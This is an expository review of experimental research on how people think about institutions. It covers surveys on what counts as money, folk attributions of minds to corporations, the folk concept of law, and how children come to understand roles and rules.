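Study 4 was an attempt to find out why original purpose matters at all. The researchers asked 195 people to name three properties of money, and took the twenty most common answers. Two new groups, of 195 and 188 people, then judged these properties. They said whether a dollar bill has each property because of the community's current rules and practices or because its creators made it that way. They also judged whether the property is central, meaning that money has it by virtue of being money. One of the groups chose between fixed answers, and these are some of its results:

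| Property | Times named | Explained by current rules and practices | Explained by creators' decision | Judged central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium of exchange | 75 | 69% | 28% | 96% |
| Paper | 68 | 14% | 83% | 66% |
| Valuable | 55 | 77% | 21% | 94% |
| Green | 54 | 14% | 80% | 61% |
| Dirty | 11 | 23% | 13% | 48% |
| Has a serial number | 6 | 29% | 68% | 75% |

People named physical properties such as greenness 38 per cent more often than social ones such as value, yet they judged the social ones more central. They mostly explained the social properties by what the community does now, and the physical ones by what the creators wanted. (For dirt, they sensibly preferred "something else".)

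This may explain why many people hesitate over an old dollar. It no longer buys anything, but nobody can explain its portrait and serial number without mentioning that someone made it to be money. A shell doesn't raise this question because nobody made it to be money. The researchers compare old currency to a broken broom, which is useless for sweeping but exists only because someone wanted a broom. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can make a broom, but a dollar bill made by a private person is counterfeit.

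The results depend a good deal on how the researchers asked the question. When people had to answer true or false, 61 per cent agreed that money is green by virtue of being money. Other respondents, using a six-point scale, rated greenness 1.87 and even being a medium of exchange only 3.46. Likewise, people who had to choose one explanation for the social properties clearly preferred current practices, but people who rated each explanation separately gave current practices 4.78 and the creators' decision nearly the same, 4.63. It is safer to rely on the contrast between social and physical properties than on any single percentage.

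The people who had named the properties also answered a shorter version of Study 1. Forty-five per cent accepted both the old dollars and the objects in use, 40 per cent accepted only the objects in use, and 16 per cent accepted only the dollars. The share who judged by current use alone was the same as in Study 1, but fewer people judged by original purpose alone. How some people decide may therefore depend on what they have just been thinking about.

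### Disagreeing about the word and agreeing about the shells

A quarter of the respondents in the first two studies apparently thought that the thing everybody paid with was not money. But when the statement was "This counts as money in post-America", the average was 5.61 for the objects in use and 1.57 for the dollars. Nearly everyone therefore understood what a person there could spend, but they disagreed about whether to call it "money".

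To trade, people only need to agree about what others will accept. In the earlier example, the baker needs to know whether the miller will take her token, not what he calls it. Ordinary banknotes don't reveal the disagreement either, because they have all three features: the government made them to be money, people recognise them as money, and shops take them. Two people could therefore do business all their lives without discovering that their criteria differ.

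The criterion matters more when someone has to apply the word "money" itself. Suppose a man leaves "all the money in my house" to his niece, and the house contains a drawer of banknotes that have been withdrawn from circulation. His heirs may well find that they have different concepts of money. Central banks face a more serious version of the problem when they measure how much money there is. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) gives the example of money market funds, which many investors treat almost like cash. The European Central Bank includes shares in these funds in its money statistics and the Bank of England leaves them out, although both banks know what an investor can do with such a share.

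Guala and colleagues measured only what people call money. Participants did not have to trade a loaf of bread for a shell, and someone who insists that an old dollar is still money might refuse to accept one. The stories also told readers that other people reliably accepted the shells, which a real trader would have to find out. An experiment in which people traded with each other could show whether those with different criteria behave differently, which these studies cannot do.

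We also do not know how far the results hold outside the United States. Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger, more liberal and less religious than Americans in general. The researchers note that Americans are used to paying without cash, which may make it easier for them to separate money from any particular object. They expect that people without this experience would answer similarly, but they have not tested this. They also predict that if a society gave up cash completely, people would count the digital payments or records as money, and many would still count the old notes as money too.

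### Can a community be wrong about money?

Tieffenbach (2018), in *Review of F. Guala, Understanding Institutions*, asks whom we should consult to find out what money is. Economists are the obvious experts, but most philosophers who write about the question ignore them. Besides economists and philosophers, we could consult ordinary people. If things are money because people count them as money, people's judgments seem to have a special authority that they lack on the chemistry of gold. But people might keep an institution going while being quite mistaken about how it works.

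Thomasson grants a community this authority only over which conditions are *enough* to make something money. The community can still be wrong about which are *necessary*. For example, everyone could mistakenly believe that no currency can work without gold behind it. The authority belongs to the community as a whole and covers only that community's own institutions. Outsiders have to discover the facts about another society's money, and may get them completely wrong.

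Guala (2010), in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, rejects the idea that people cannot be wrong about some features of institutions. He argues that this idea does not follow from the theory of collective intentionality, and that it is false of money. Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018), in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, explain that he goes further in his later book and uses the idea as an objection to theories like Searle's. If money depended on our accepting it as money, we could test a hypothesis about money by examining our own beliefs, and science would have nothing to discover. But social scientists do study institutions, so Guala concludes that institutions do not depend on acceptance in this way.

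Mäkelä and colleagues reply that the argument confuses the members of a community with the scientists who study it. On Searle's theory, the members cannot be massively wrong about whether they have money, but a scientist can still be wrong about it. They also point out that a society accepts something as *its* currency, while the general kind, money, includes the currencies of all societies. Americans can therefore have authority over what counts as a dollar without having any over what dollars and cowry shells have in common.

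This reply is convincing, and it is compatible with economists making discoveries about money. Although people decide by agreement which notes to use, their agreement doesn't determine what will happen to prices if the government prints twice as many.

Agreement may not be enough to settle even what a particular thing is. Khalidi imagines a border skirmish between two countries that escalates and drags on until it becomes a war, although nobody at the time considers it one. He thinks everyone could also agree that a riotous gathering is a cocktail party when it is really a brawl. Wars and parties have causes and effects that people can misjudge. Khalidi puts money in the same class as war because instances of both can go unrecognised.

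Borderline cases are another difficulty for the idea that people cannot be wrong about what is money. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* argues that experts would not be puzzled by cases like the money market funds if the accepted conditions settled what is money and people had infallible access to those conditions. This is a problem for the view that a community's beliefs settle every case. It is less of a problem for the claim that meeting the accepted conditions is sufficient for something to be money, since a community can be certain that its banknotes are money without having decided whether fund shares are.

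The surveys count against the view that philosophers can find out what money is by consulting a single ordinary concept, since people's criteria differ. They do not refute Thomasson, because the respondents were outsiders to post-America and Vawnsie Island. If the people of post-America accept that shells are money, then on her view a respondent in Connecticut or Ohio who disagrees is mistaken.

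## How do people think about corporations and laws?

Unlike a shell or an old dollar bill, which people can look at before deciding whether it is money, a corporation or a law can't be seen. Yet people talk about companies as if they had plans and wishes, and they say that some laws are not really laws. Researchers have tried to find out how literally people mean these statements.

### What a company can intend but not feel

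In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published a study in which people rated ten sentences about an imaginary firm, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed beliefs, intentions or decisions to Acme, and the other five attributed joy, pain and similar states of *phenomenal consciousness*, meaning states that feel like something to be in. In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery report average ratings of 5.2 to 6.6 for the first group and 2.1 to 4.7 for the second.

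In another of their studies, people gave 6.1 to "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" but only 2.8 to "Acme Corp. is feeling regret". Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think a company can regret something but cannot feel regret. Reuter writes in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that everyday usage fits this conclusion, because phrases like "Microsoft intends" are common in large collections of English text, while phrases that attribute feelings to Microsoft do not occur.

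Sytsma and Machery suggest instead that people may refuse to ascribe pain to a company simply because it can't smile, wince or lie awake at night, and so can't behave like something in pain. They repeated the ratings with 51 students and gave 22 others a list of sentences about Acme's behaviour.

| Sentence about Acme Corporation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
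| is suing GenCorp | 6.2 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| has insomnia | 2.0 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

The students distinguished suing from eating a burrito as sharply as they distinguished intending from feeling pain. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people deny that companies have feelings or only notice what companies cannot do.

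The result about regret has a simpler problem. Only the sentence without "feeling" mentioned what Acme regretted. When Sytsma and Machery reversed this, "is feeling regret about its recent decision" got 3.9 and "Acme Corporation regrets" got 3.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their comparison isn't fair either, since "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence and would sound odd about a person too. Adam Arico ran a better test in 2010, which Reuter describes. He tested every combination of the two factors for both McDonald's and a man called Donald. Adding "feeling" made no difference, but saying what the emotion was about made a large one. People still found it stranger to call McDonald's upset than Donald, mainly when the sentence gave no reason.

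Knobe and Prinz also asked about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Knobe and Prinz suggested that people may deny feelings to anything that consists of other agents. But Knobe later reported in *Scientific American* that people ascribed the same pattern of mental states to God as to Google, and God does not consist of other agents. Sytsma and Machery's explanation fits better, because the chair has a body and behaves like an individual.

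People readily ascribe intentions and decisions to companies. Bryce Huebner and colleagues replicated this finding in 2010, although they also found significant differences between cultures. However, the claim that the word "feeling" marks the limit of what people will ascribe to a company has not held up.

### The company's mind or its members' minds

Someone who says that Acme wants to change its image may mean only that its managers do. *Thinking things and feeling things* (Phelan, Arico and Nichols, 2013) argues that people generally understand such sentences to be about the group's members. When people were asked to replace the group's name with a pronoun, they were more likely to choose a plural one if the sentence ascribed a mental state to the group. It made no difference whether the state was an intention or a feeling.

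Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested whether people would attribute a mental state to a group without attributing it to the group's members. They gave 116 Yale students and staff eight short stories. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and can't stand classical music, while others want classical and dislike punk, so the association settles on classic rock. Some participants were asked whether the association preferred classic rock, others whether *any* member did, and others whether *each* member did.

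In stories like this one, people agreed that the group had the preference or the knowledge, but agreed much less that any member had it. The pattern reversed in another story, where the members of an organisation that fights the death penalty set up a historical society with exactly the same membership. People were much more willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the historical society did.

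This does not contradict Phelan and colleagues. People may take a sentence about a company as shorthand for its members when they know nothing else, and distinguish the company from its members when a story gives them a reason to. That reason is often the group's rules. The association "prefers" classic rock because its decision procedure produced that result, and the historical society has no view on executions because its members founded it for another purpose. Similarly, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, a corporation can be in debt while all its employees and stockholders are in excellent financial shape.

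Jenkins and colleagues then scanned the brains of 19 people with functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants read 180 statements about people, companies or statistics. In one example, George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down. In another version United Food Corp. was sure of it, and in a third, statistics showed it. The researchers looked at three regions that are usually more active when people think about other people's minds. All three were more active for statements about people and companies than for those about statistics, and none differed significantly between people and companies.

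In a second task, participants predicted whether Hailwood or the company would, for example, recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the incident. The questions contained no words for mental states. Again the researchers found no significant difference between the person and the company.

This evidence is limited, partly because a study with 19 participants could easily miss a modest difference. In the prediction task, the right temporo-parietal junction, the region most closely linked to thinking about beliefs, was no more active than at rest for either the person or the company. Jenkins and colleagues also accept that participants may have been thinking about the company's members, although the statements mentioned none. The scans do suggest that people have no separate mental system for companies and that they use some of the same abilities to understand United Food Corp. as to understand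 George Hailwood, but they cannot show whether a company has a mind.

### Is a wicked statute still law?

Philosophers have argued since Plato over whether an evil rule can be law. *Legal positivists* say that it can, because whether a rule is law depends only on social facts, such as whether the legislature passed it. *Natural law* theorists say that law is moral by nature, so a deeply unjust rule is defective as law or is not law at all. Searle's "X counts as Y" fits positivism more naturally, because if a country accepts that whatever its parliament passes counts as law, then even a vile statute is law once parliament passes it.

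Both sides have claimed that ordinary people agree with them. Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020) tested these claims in *The Folk Concept of Law*. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work, they surveyed 390 college students who had not yet studied legal philosophy. One experiment described Figuria, a society of law-abiding citizens whose constitution gives an elected assembly unlimited power to make laws and mentions no individual rights. The assembly passes a racist statute out of a belief in white supremacy.

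The students could regard the statute as law like any other, or as no law at all. Flanagan and Hannikainen considered a third possibility, that people treat law as a *dual character concept*. Such a concept has two separate tests for membership, one based on facts and the other on values. "Scientist" is an example. If a researcher runs experiments for a living but has no interest in the results, most people say she is a scientist in one sense but not a true scientist. "Second cousin" is not a dual character concept, since most people deny that relatives must like each other to be true second cousins.

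Flanagan and Hannikainen found that people do not regard an evil rule as fully law. They had expected their results to support legal positivism, as most legal theorists would have.

*Lawful, but Not Really* (Flanagan and de Almeida, 2024) followed this up with two studies of 697 people in total. Many participants said that conduct banned by an immoral statute is not truly illegal. Many also said that immoral conduct is truly illegal even if nobody ever explicitly prohibited it. The second answer is more surprising because no legislature has acted, but it is what we would expect from a dual character concept. Similarly, a person who is avidly curious about the world but has never run an experiment is, in one sense, a true scientist (Jotwell).

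These results count against the claim that positivism simply describes the ordinary concept of law. They count less against the view that collective recognition keeps laws in existence. The word "truly" prompts people to think about what law ought to be, and someone who thinks a racist statute is not truly law may still expect the police to enforce it. Similarly, people disagreed about whether to call old dollars "money" but agreed about what a person in post-America could spend. Flanagan and de Almeida note that historians readily speak of Hitler's Nuremberg Laws and the Jim Crow Laws of the American South. A historian can call them laws without endorsing them.

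Part of the ordinary concept of law, unlike the concept of money, seems not to depend on what the community recognises. Outsiders have no say in what counts as money on Vawnsie Island, but a student who judges Figuria's statute by a moral standard probably thinks that the standard applies to Figuria whether or not its citizens accept it.

### Matching other people's reading of a rule

People must also decide what a law requires, and a rule's wording can conflict with its purpose. Suppose a sign bans vehicles from a park, and an ambulance needs to drive in to reach someone who has collapsed. Letting the ambulance in would violate the wording of the rule but fit its purpose, which is presumably to keep the park safe and quiet.

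Most people would let the ambulance in. But suppose two wardens at different gates have to give the same answers about a list of things, including a child's pedal car, an electric wheelchair and an ice-cream van. If they go by the purpose of the rule, they may disagree, because one may think the rule is meant to prevent noise and the other may think it is meant to prevent accidents. Both can see the word "vehicle", however, and each knows that the other can see it too. A warden who mainly wants to match her colleague therefore has a reason to go by the wording, even if she thinks the purpose matters more.

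Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) found this effect in an experiment, where people who needed to coordinate with others relied less on a rule's purpose and more on its wording. The surveys about money provide less direct evidence that other people shape a shared concept, because respondents didn't need to give the same answer as anyone else and could use whatever criterion they liked. In the experiment, the need to match others changed how people applied the rule, without anyone having to persuade them that the wording was morally better or closer to what the lawmaker wanted.

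The result supports Lewis's account of convention, on which people follow a regularity because they expect others to. It doesn't show that people's private understanding of the rule has changed. A warden may turn the ambulance away and still think the rule was never meant for ambulances. But in public, people can rely on the reading that others will act on, just as the baker relies on what the miller will accept.

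A German court case shows what can happen when judges do not keep to the wording. *Folk Concepts and the Effective Regulation of New Technologies* (Lenaerts and Waltermann, 2024) describes how the film company Ufa hired the director Erik Charell in February 1933. His contract allowed Ufa to withdraw if "illness, death or a similar reason" prevented him from directing. About a month after paying him an advance of 26,000 Reichsmarks, Ufa withdrew and demanded the money back. Charell was not ill, but he was Jewish, and every court up to the Supreme Court decided for Ufa. The judges read "similar reason" broadly, in the spirit of the new regime, and neither party could have worked out this reading from the contract's wording.

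Lenaerts and Waltermann use the Charell case to argue that legal and ordinary concepts change each other. German registrars began refusing marriages between Jews and non-Jews before a statute banned them in September 1935, and in 1934 the interior minister had to remind the registrars that the existing law still applied. A literal reading would have protected Charell in 1933 and these couples until the ban, but it would have protected nobody afterwards, because the wording itself was then unjust.

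### Are these concepts abstract?

Psychologists usually class words like "contract" and "justice" as abstract because they don't refer to anything people can see or touch. But a lawyer who handles contracts every day may think of them differently from someone who has only signed a lease. In *Is justice grounded?*, Villani, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2021) compared 289 law students and legal professionals with 278 people from other fields, all from the Bologna area. Each participant used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 56 words for institutions, scientific and mathematical ideas, foods, and artefacts such as hammers. Different participants used different scales, so each comparison includes only about 15 to 23 people per group.

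Overall, people found institutional words such as "contract" and "norm" about as abstract as scientific words such as "energy". On a scale where 7 meant very concrete, the institutional words averaged 4.1, the scientific words 4.0 and words for artefacts 6.7. But the institutional words brought social situations to mind far more strongly, scoring 5.7 against 2.8 for the scientific words.

The two groups gave the institutional words these average ratings:

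| What participants rated | Law group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| How concrete the word is | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| How easily a context comes to mind | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| How familiar the word is | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| How positive its emotions are | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| How far they learned it through language, not experience | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| How far they experience it by touch | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the first scale, the only one that asked directly about abstractness. They differed more in how easily they could connect the words with situations. The law group's score for touch was only 2.1, well below the 4.8 that participants as a whole gave to artefacts, and the difference between the groups was not significant for the institutional words alone. Villani and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that jurists think of institutions as more physical, almost as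 tools they can touch.

The researchers also separated specific institutions, such as "contract", "marriage" and "parliament", from the general ideas behind them, such as "norm", "duty" and "justice". Both groups found the specific institutions more concrete. But the law group rated the general ideas as more concrete than the other group did, and found it much easier to think of a context for them. A law student who hears "justice" may think of a particular trial or statute, while someone else may think only of fairness.

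"Abstract" therefore has two senses. A corporation is abstract because it is not a physical object, and legal training doesn't change that. But a concept can also seem abstract to a person because she has few situations to connect it with, and it can come to seem less abstract as she gains experience. In the terms used earlier, experts and laypeople can share the content of "contract" while the expert's conception is richer in examples.

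The study cannot show that legal training caused the differences, because people who choose law may already have thought differently about it. The law group also had limited expertise, with an average age of 22 and fewer than three years at university. They reported learning the institutional words earlier in childhood than the others did. Law school can hardly have caused that, though people who know a word well may assume they have known it longer.

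In an earlier study, summarised by Villani and colleagues, Corrado Roversi and colleagues tested whether people think about institutions the way they think about artefacts. Participants listed whatever properties came to mind for artefacts such as a screwdriver, institutional entities such as ownership, and social entities such as a choir. They tended to name parts for the screwdriver, such as its handle, rules and typical examples for ownership, such as a will, and a situation for the choir, such as a concert.

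Roversi and colleagues concluded that institutional concepts are closer to artefact concepts than to social ones. Whether an item was concrete or abstract made little difference to people's answers about institutions and artefacts, but more to their answers about social entities. The resemblance is limited, since people still thought of parts for artefacts and rules for institutions. But it fits the earlier finding that many people judge old currency partly by what its makers intended, as they might judge a broken broom.

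## How do children learn about institutions, and with what mental tools?

Nearly all adults know that an old banknote buys nothing once people stop accepting it, though many judge it partly by what its makers intended. Three-year-olds already object when someone breaks a rule about what counts as what, but most children are eight or nine before they understand that money and officials depend on other people's recognition. Psychologists disagree about which mental abilities allow children to understand this.

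### Protests in pretend play

Suppose a three-year-old and an adult are pretending to wash, using a wooden block as soap, and a puppet joins in but pretends to eat the block. In experiments of this kind by the psychologists Hannes Rakoczy, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues, children often protest that the puppet is doing it wrong.

In the game, the block counts as soap, much as a bill from the right printer counts as money in the United States. The child knows that the block is not really soap, so she is defending a rule that exists only because the players adopted it. She also applies the rule to someone else, telling the puppet that it mustn't eat the soap, not just that she would rather it didn't. In *Institutional Actors*, Noyes, Keil and Dunham take such protests as a sign that young children understand that conventions create obligations. Children also seem to think of rules as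 belonging to particular groups. In an experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, whether young children enforced a social norm depended on the rule-breaker's group.

But a child can protest without knowing what the rule depends on. She may think that's just how the game goes, and her protest doesn't show what she would expect if all the players decided the block was bread. Pretend soap also has no effects that need explaining, because the block never has to clean anything. Real money buys bread, and to understand why the baker hands over the loaf, a child has to think about what other people will accept.

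### Officials whom nobody recognises

To test whether children understand this dependence, Noyes and colleagues distinguished *standard actions*, which require only ability, from *institutional actions*, which succeed only if the community recognises the person as having a certain role. For example, a retired farmer can still grow carrots, but a retired registrar can no longer marry a couple by reading out the words of the ceremony.

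In the first study, 120 children aged 4 to 11 at a Massachusetts school heard about Vawnsie Island, the invented place also used in the surveys of adults. They learned about six jobs. Three involved standard actions (healing people, building things and growing food), and three involved making rules, starting meetings and deciding on punishments. The people who punished rule-breakers, for example, were called Cauters. One day all the Vawnsies decided that different people were now the Cauters and the old ones no longer were. The experimenter checked that the child had understood the change, then asked whether one of the former Cauters could still make up a punishment if she wanted to.

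The word "can" caused trouble because it may mean "is able to" or "is allowed to". Even the oldest children were split equally on whether people who had lost the job of healing, building or growing could still do it. In the second study, 90 children aged 4 to 9 at a Connecticut school were therefore asked about results, such as whether two islanders would still become best friends if a former officiant gave the speech at their ceremony, or whether people would still laugh if a former joke-teller told them a very funny joke.

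This table shows how often children said that the action would no longer be possible, or would no longer have its result:

| Age | Study 1: institutional actions | Study 1: standard actions | Study 2: institutional actions | Study 2: standard actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 26% | 19% | 32% | 28% |
| 6–7 | 62% | 42% | 41% | 16% |
| 8–9 | 82% | 49% | 77% | 8% |
| 10–11 | 84% | 50% | – | – |

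The four- and five-year-olds mostly thought that everything would still work, and they were almost as likely to say so about the speech at the ceremony as about the joke. The eight- and nine-year-olds in the second study sharply distinguished ordinary actions from all three institutional ones, which were signing a special paper so that people could exchange it for money, making two people best friends, and scoring points in a game. Noyes and colleagues conclude that older children have a general understanding of institutions and don't just know facts about particular jobs.

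Individual children varied a good deal around these averages. In the second study, 20 of the 30 eight- and nine-year-olds gave mostly mature answers, but eight still answered mostly like the youngest group. Three of the 30 youngest children gave mostly mature answers.

The youngest children may also understand more than they showed. They had to remember long descriptions, and in the first study the difference between their answers for the two kinds of action just missed statistical significance. Their typical answer was always "yes", and small children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the subject. This habit makes it harder to say when the understanding begins, though it cannot explain why older children distinguish a ceremony from a joke.

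### Dollars and hammers

The same three researchers had earlier found a similar pattern with objects. According to the Yale Daily News, they described communities that had stopped using things such as dollar bills or hammers, and young children thought a dollar would still be useful even if nobody in the United States used dollars. Noyes told the newspaper that it is "really not until eight or nine" that children firmly understand that money keeps its value because of what people do.

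Young children made the same mistake about a currency the researchers had invented, so the mistake does not come only from long familiarity with dollars. Noyes and colleagues suggest that children may assume something in the paper itself makes a banknote work, just as a hammer's shape makes it good for driving nails.

A four-year-old who gives the usual answer for her age is wrong about what an old dollar can do. Adults who say that the dollar is still money, by contrast, know that it won't buy anything in post-America.

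We don't know how children who rarely see cash would answer. King, Emery and colleagues (2025) note in *The Development of Socioeconomic Cognition in Childhood* that research on children and money has mostly dealt with physical currency, and often with small groups of white American children from better-off families. A child whose parents pay by phone sees no banknote that seems to have the power to buy things, so she might find it easier to see that money depends on other people, or she might think the phone has that power.

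### Why children follow the rule years before they understand it

The three-year-old who defends the soap has to know a rule and notice that someone has broken it, while the five-year-old who trusts the abandoned dollar has to imagine that people no longer follow a rule and work out what would change. Thomasson points out that someone can know that shells are money without knowing why. Children can likewise take part in an institution, and even enforce its rules, without understanding what keeps it going.

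Pretend play also makes the agreement unusually easy to see. The child is one of two or three players and sees them start and stop treating a block as soap, but she has never seen people start or stop treating banknotes as money. Noyes gave the Yale Daily News a similar explanation, that children have little contact with the bureaucracy that creates money, passports and borders. Children do join and leave groups themselves and, consistent with this explanation, they understand quite early that a person joins a group when she and the group recognise her as a member.

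Understanding a single social fact also differs from understanding a kind. Three-year-olds can reason about ownership ("this truck is yours") and joint commitments ("we are playing together"). But to understand money or senators, a child needs a general idea of how a status works that she can apply to new cases. Even with ownership, this takes time. According to research that Noyes and colleagues cite, children are well into primary school before they understand that a convention can change whether "This is mine" is true.

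Noyes and colleagues think that young children have the pieces of this idea but struggle to put them together. They suspect that children later start to explain things differently, rather than just learning more facts. They propose testing whether executive function or verbal ability better predicts success among six- and seven-year-olds, who are in the middle of the change. Some changes in how children explain things depend on executive function, which includes the ability to hold several premises in mind and suppress a first answer, while learning facts depends more on verbal ability.

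It would also help to ask the child who has just protested about the soap whether the block would still be soap if all the players agreed that it was bread. If three-year-olds said no, children's later difficulty would probably come from the size and age of real institutions. If they said yes, it would come from the idea of a status itself.

### Older theories of stages

Psychologists began systematically studying children's economic understanding in the 1980s, mostly based on Jean Piaget's theory that thinking develops through a fixed series of stages. *The Effects of Activating the Money Concept* (Trzcińska and Sekścińska, 2016) reports that researchers proposed three to ten economic stages. Later work combined these into three phases, in which a child first understands nothing, then some isolated ideas, and finally how those ideas are connected.

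At four or five, children know that people pay in shops, but they treat shopping as a kind of ritual and think one coin buys one thing. Five- and six-year-olds believe that a bigger note or coin is worth more. At seven they can hand over the exact price, and at nine they can change a note into coins. Only at about eleven do they connect buying with selling and understand profit. These ages come partly from studies of 100 children in Italy and 700 in Poland. King and colleagues report similar mistakes among American preschoolers, some of whom think that a nickel is worth more than a dime because it is larger, and that an adult who runs out of money can simply ask the bank for more.

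Trzcińska and Sekścińska checked this account with 24 children aged six to eight in Warsaw. All of them knew that money is for buying things, but only one answered every question correctly. When the experimenter owed 7.21 zloty and offered a ten-zloty note, 21 per cent gave the right change. When asked which of several objects people now use to pay in Poland, 54 per cent included old notes or coins that Poland had withdrawn in 1997. This looks like the mistake about the abandoned dollar, but it is weaker evidence because the children were born long after the withdrawal and may not have known about it.

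The stage theories mainly describe how well children handle money and how much they know about the economy, neither of which requires much understanding of what makes something money. A seven-year-old can count out the right coins while believing that they would still work as money on a desert island. Across the two lines of research, children seem to master working out change at about the same age as they learn that money depends on people recognizing it as money, and to understand profit later. This comparison is rough because the studies come from different countries and decades.

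Experience matters as well as age. King and colleagues describe a 1947 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Goodman in which ten-year-old Americans saw coins as larger than plain discs of the same size. The effect was stronger among poorer children.

### Tomasello: institutions as shared intentions

Tomasello attributes the underlying ability to *shared intentionality*, the human capacity to form joint goals and to think of what "we" are doing. On his account, infants begin to share attention and goals with a partner around their first birthday. By about three, they extend the "we" to a whole group and begin to treat its conventions as binding on all members. On this view, an institution is a much larger version of the game with the soap.

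This resembles Searle's collective intentionality, but Searle attributes it to many species, whereas Tomasello thinks other apes coordinate their actions without forming a joint goal in the human sense. The legal philosopher Corrado Roversi takes a related view of law. *On the Cognitive Foundations of Legal Reality* (Roversi, 2023) treats legal facts as a subset of institutional facts and describes collective intentionality as "the grammar of cooperation".

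Children's protests in pretend play support Tomasello's view, as does the finding that three-year-olds can reason about joint commitments. In both cases, children understand a rule early when they are partners in the activity.

Tomasello's account less easily explains how children understand institutions they don't take part in. The eight-year-olds in Connecticut had no joint goals with the Vawnsies, yet they understood what a Vawnsie officiant could and could not do. Tomasello could reply that children first learn what a "we" is by being part of one, then apply the idea to other groups. This is plausible, but shared intentions would then explain only how the ability begins, and children would also need some way to represent the structure of a group from the outside.

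### A separate theory of roles and rules

Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), in *The Institutional Stance*, argue that people have a separate mental system for understanding institutions. An *intuitive theory* is a set of ideas that people use to explain some part of the world without having studied it. Psychologists usually credit human social life to one such theory, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham call this the *mentalistic stance* and propose a second, equally powerful theory, the *institutional stance*, which explains behaviour by people's roles and the rules attached to them.

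Jara-Ettinger and Dunham suggest that a *generative grammar* supports this stance. In linguistics, a generative grammar is a limited set of elements and rules for combining them that can produce an unlimited number of sentences. Similarly, people could build models of many different groups from a few kinds of role and relation. For instance, a child who knows what a class monitor is can immediately understand a school where the monitors elect a head monitor, who may dismiss them. The researchers hold that the stance appears early in childhood and has precursors in other social species, but that only humans can generate new structures so freely. People can use the same ability to create and change institutions.

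Jara-Ettinger and Dunham's article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which invites other researchers to comment on its main articles. The journal was still soliciting commentaries at the end of December 2025, according to Bownds (2025), in a blog post also titled *The Institutional Stance*. Bownds takes the proposal to be about an inherited ability. In their abstract, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham compare humans with other social animals and do not discuss AI.

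### A referee sends off her friend

Suppose a football player makes a dangerous tackle, and the referee, a close friend of his, sends him off. Someone who takes the mentalistic stance would explain her decision by her beliefs and desires. She likes him and doesn't want to spoil his afternoon, so we would expect her to let him stay. To explain why she sent him off, we have to add other mental states. Perhaps she wants to be fair, believes the tackle could have broken a leg, or fears for her job.

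The institutional stance gives a shorter explanation. She is the referee, he is a player, and the rules require a referee to send off a player for such a tackle. Friendship is not a role in the match, so it makes no difference. We would predict the same decision from any other referee. The stance also explains why he has to leave the pitch. If a spectator who was just as angry about the tackle waved an identical red card, no player would have to leave.

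The mentalistic stance is better at explaining what the rules leave open, such as why she hesitated, why she gave him the benefit of the doubt over an earlier foul, and why she bought him a drink afterwards.

Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, in roles, offer a simple way of combining the two. In their model, the total reward of an action is

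*total reward = personal reward + role reward*,

where the role reward counts only if the role requires the action. Personal rewards range from −1 to 1 and role rewards from 0 to 1. Say that sending off her friend has a personal reward of −0.6 for the referee, and that her role adds 0.8. The total is 0.2. If letting him stay is worth 0, she will probably send him off.

But an onlooker sees only the decision, which would make just as much sense if the referee cared nothing for her role and had a secret grudge against the player, with a personal reward of 0.2 and a role reward of 0. Another match may show which explanation is right. When a stranger about whom she has no feelings commits the same foul, her reward for sending him off is 0.8 if she cares about her role and 0 if she doesn't. So people can separate role from desire, but they usually need to see several decisions.

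Baker and colleagues asked 50 adults to watch a freelance worker called Teal choose between tasks, only some of which were paid work. The adults then judged how much Teal cared about the job and liked each task. A model that inferred rewards from Teal's choices matched their judgments well, with a correlation of 0.87, but counting how often Teal chose each task did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.92. The model still captured distinctions that counting missed, and the researchers conclude that people combine shortcuts with more structured reasoning.

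This doesn't show that people have two separate intuitive theories, because the model treats a role as another thing that makes an action rewarding to the person in it. A defender of the mentalistic stance could explain roles the same way, by adding "wants to do her job" to the referee's desires.

### What would tell the accounts apart?

Reading times provide some evidence for the institutional stance. In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger showed adults short stories a few words at a time and measured how long they spent on each part. In one story, the reader puts car keys and a phone on the counter of a repair shop. A fuller version of the research followed in August 2026, and Silicon Canals' *I need this truck moved, you’re making me late for work* gives its figures. Averaged over the repair-shop story and two similar ones,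 people spent 849 milliseconds on the last words when the mechanic took the keys, 1,021 when he took the phone, and 1,068 when another customer took the keys.

In a further study, people read about conversations in which one speaker was sometimes replaced partway through. They read the ending about as fast when one postal worker replaced another (1,352 milliseconds) as when the same customer stayed throughout (1,328 milliseconds), but more slowly when a different customer took over (1,566 milliseconds). Readers apparently treat people in the same role as interchangeable, as we would expect if they track roles as well as individuals.

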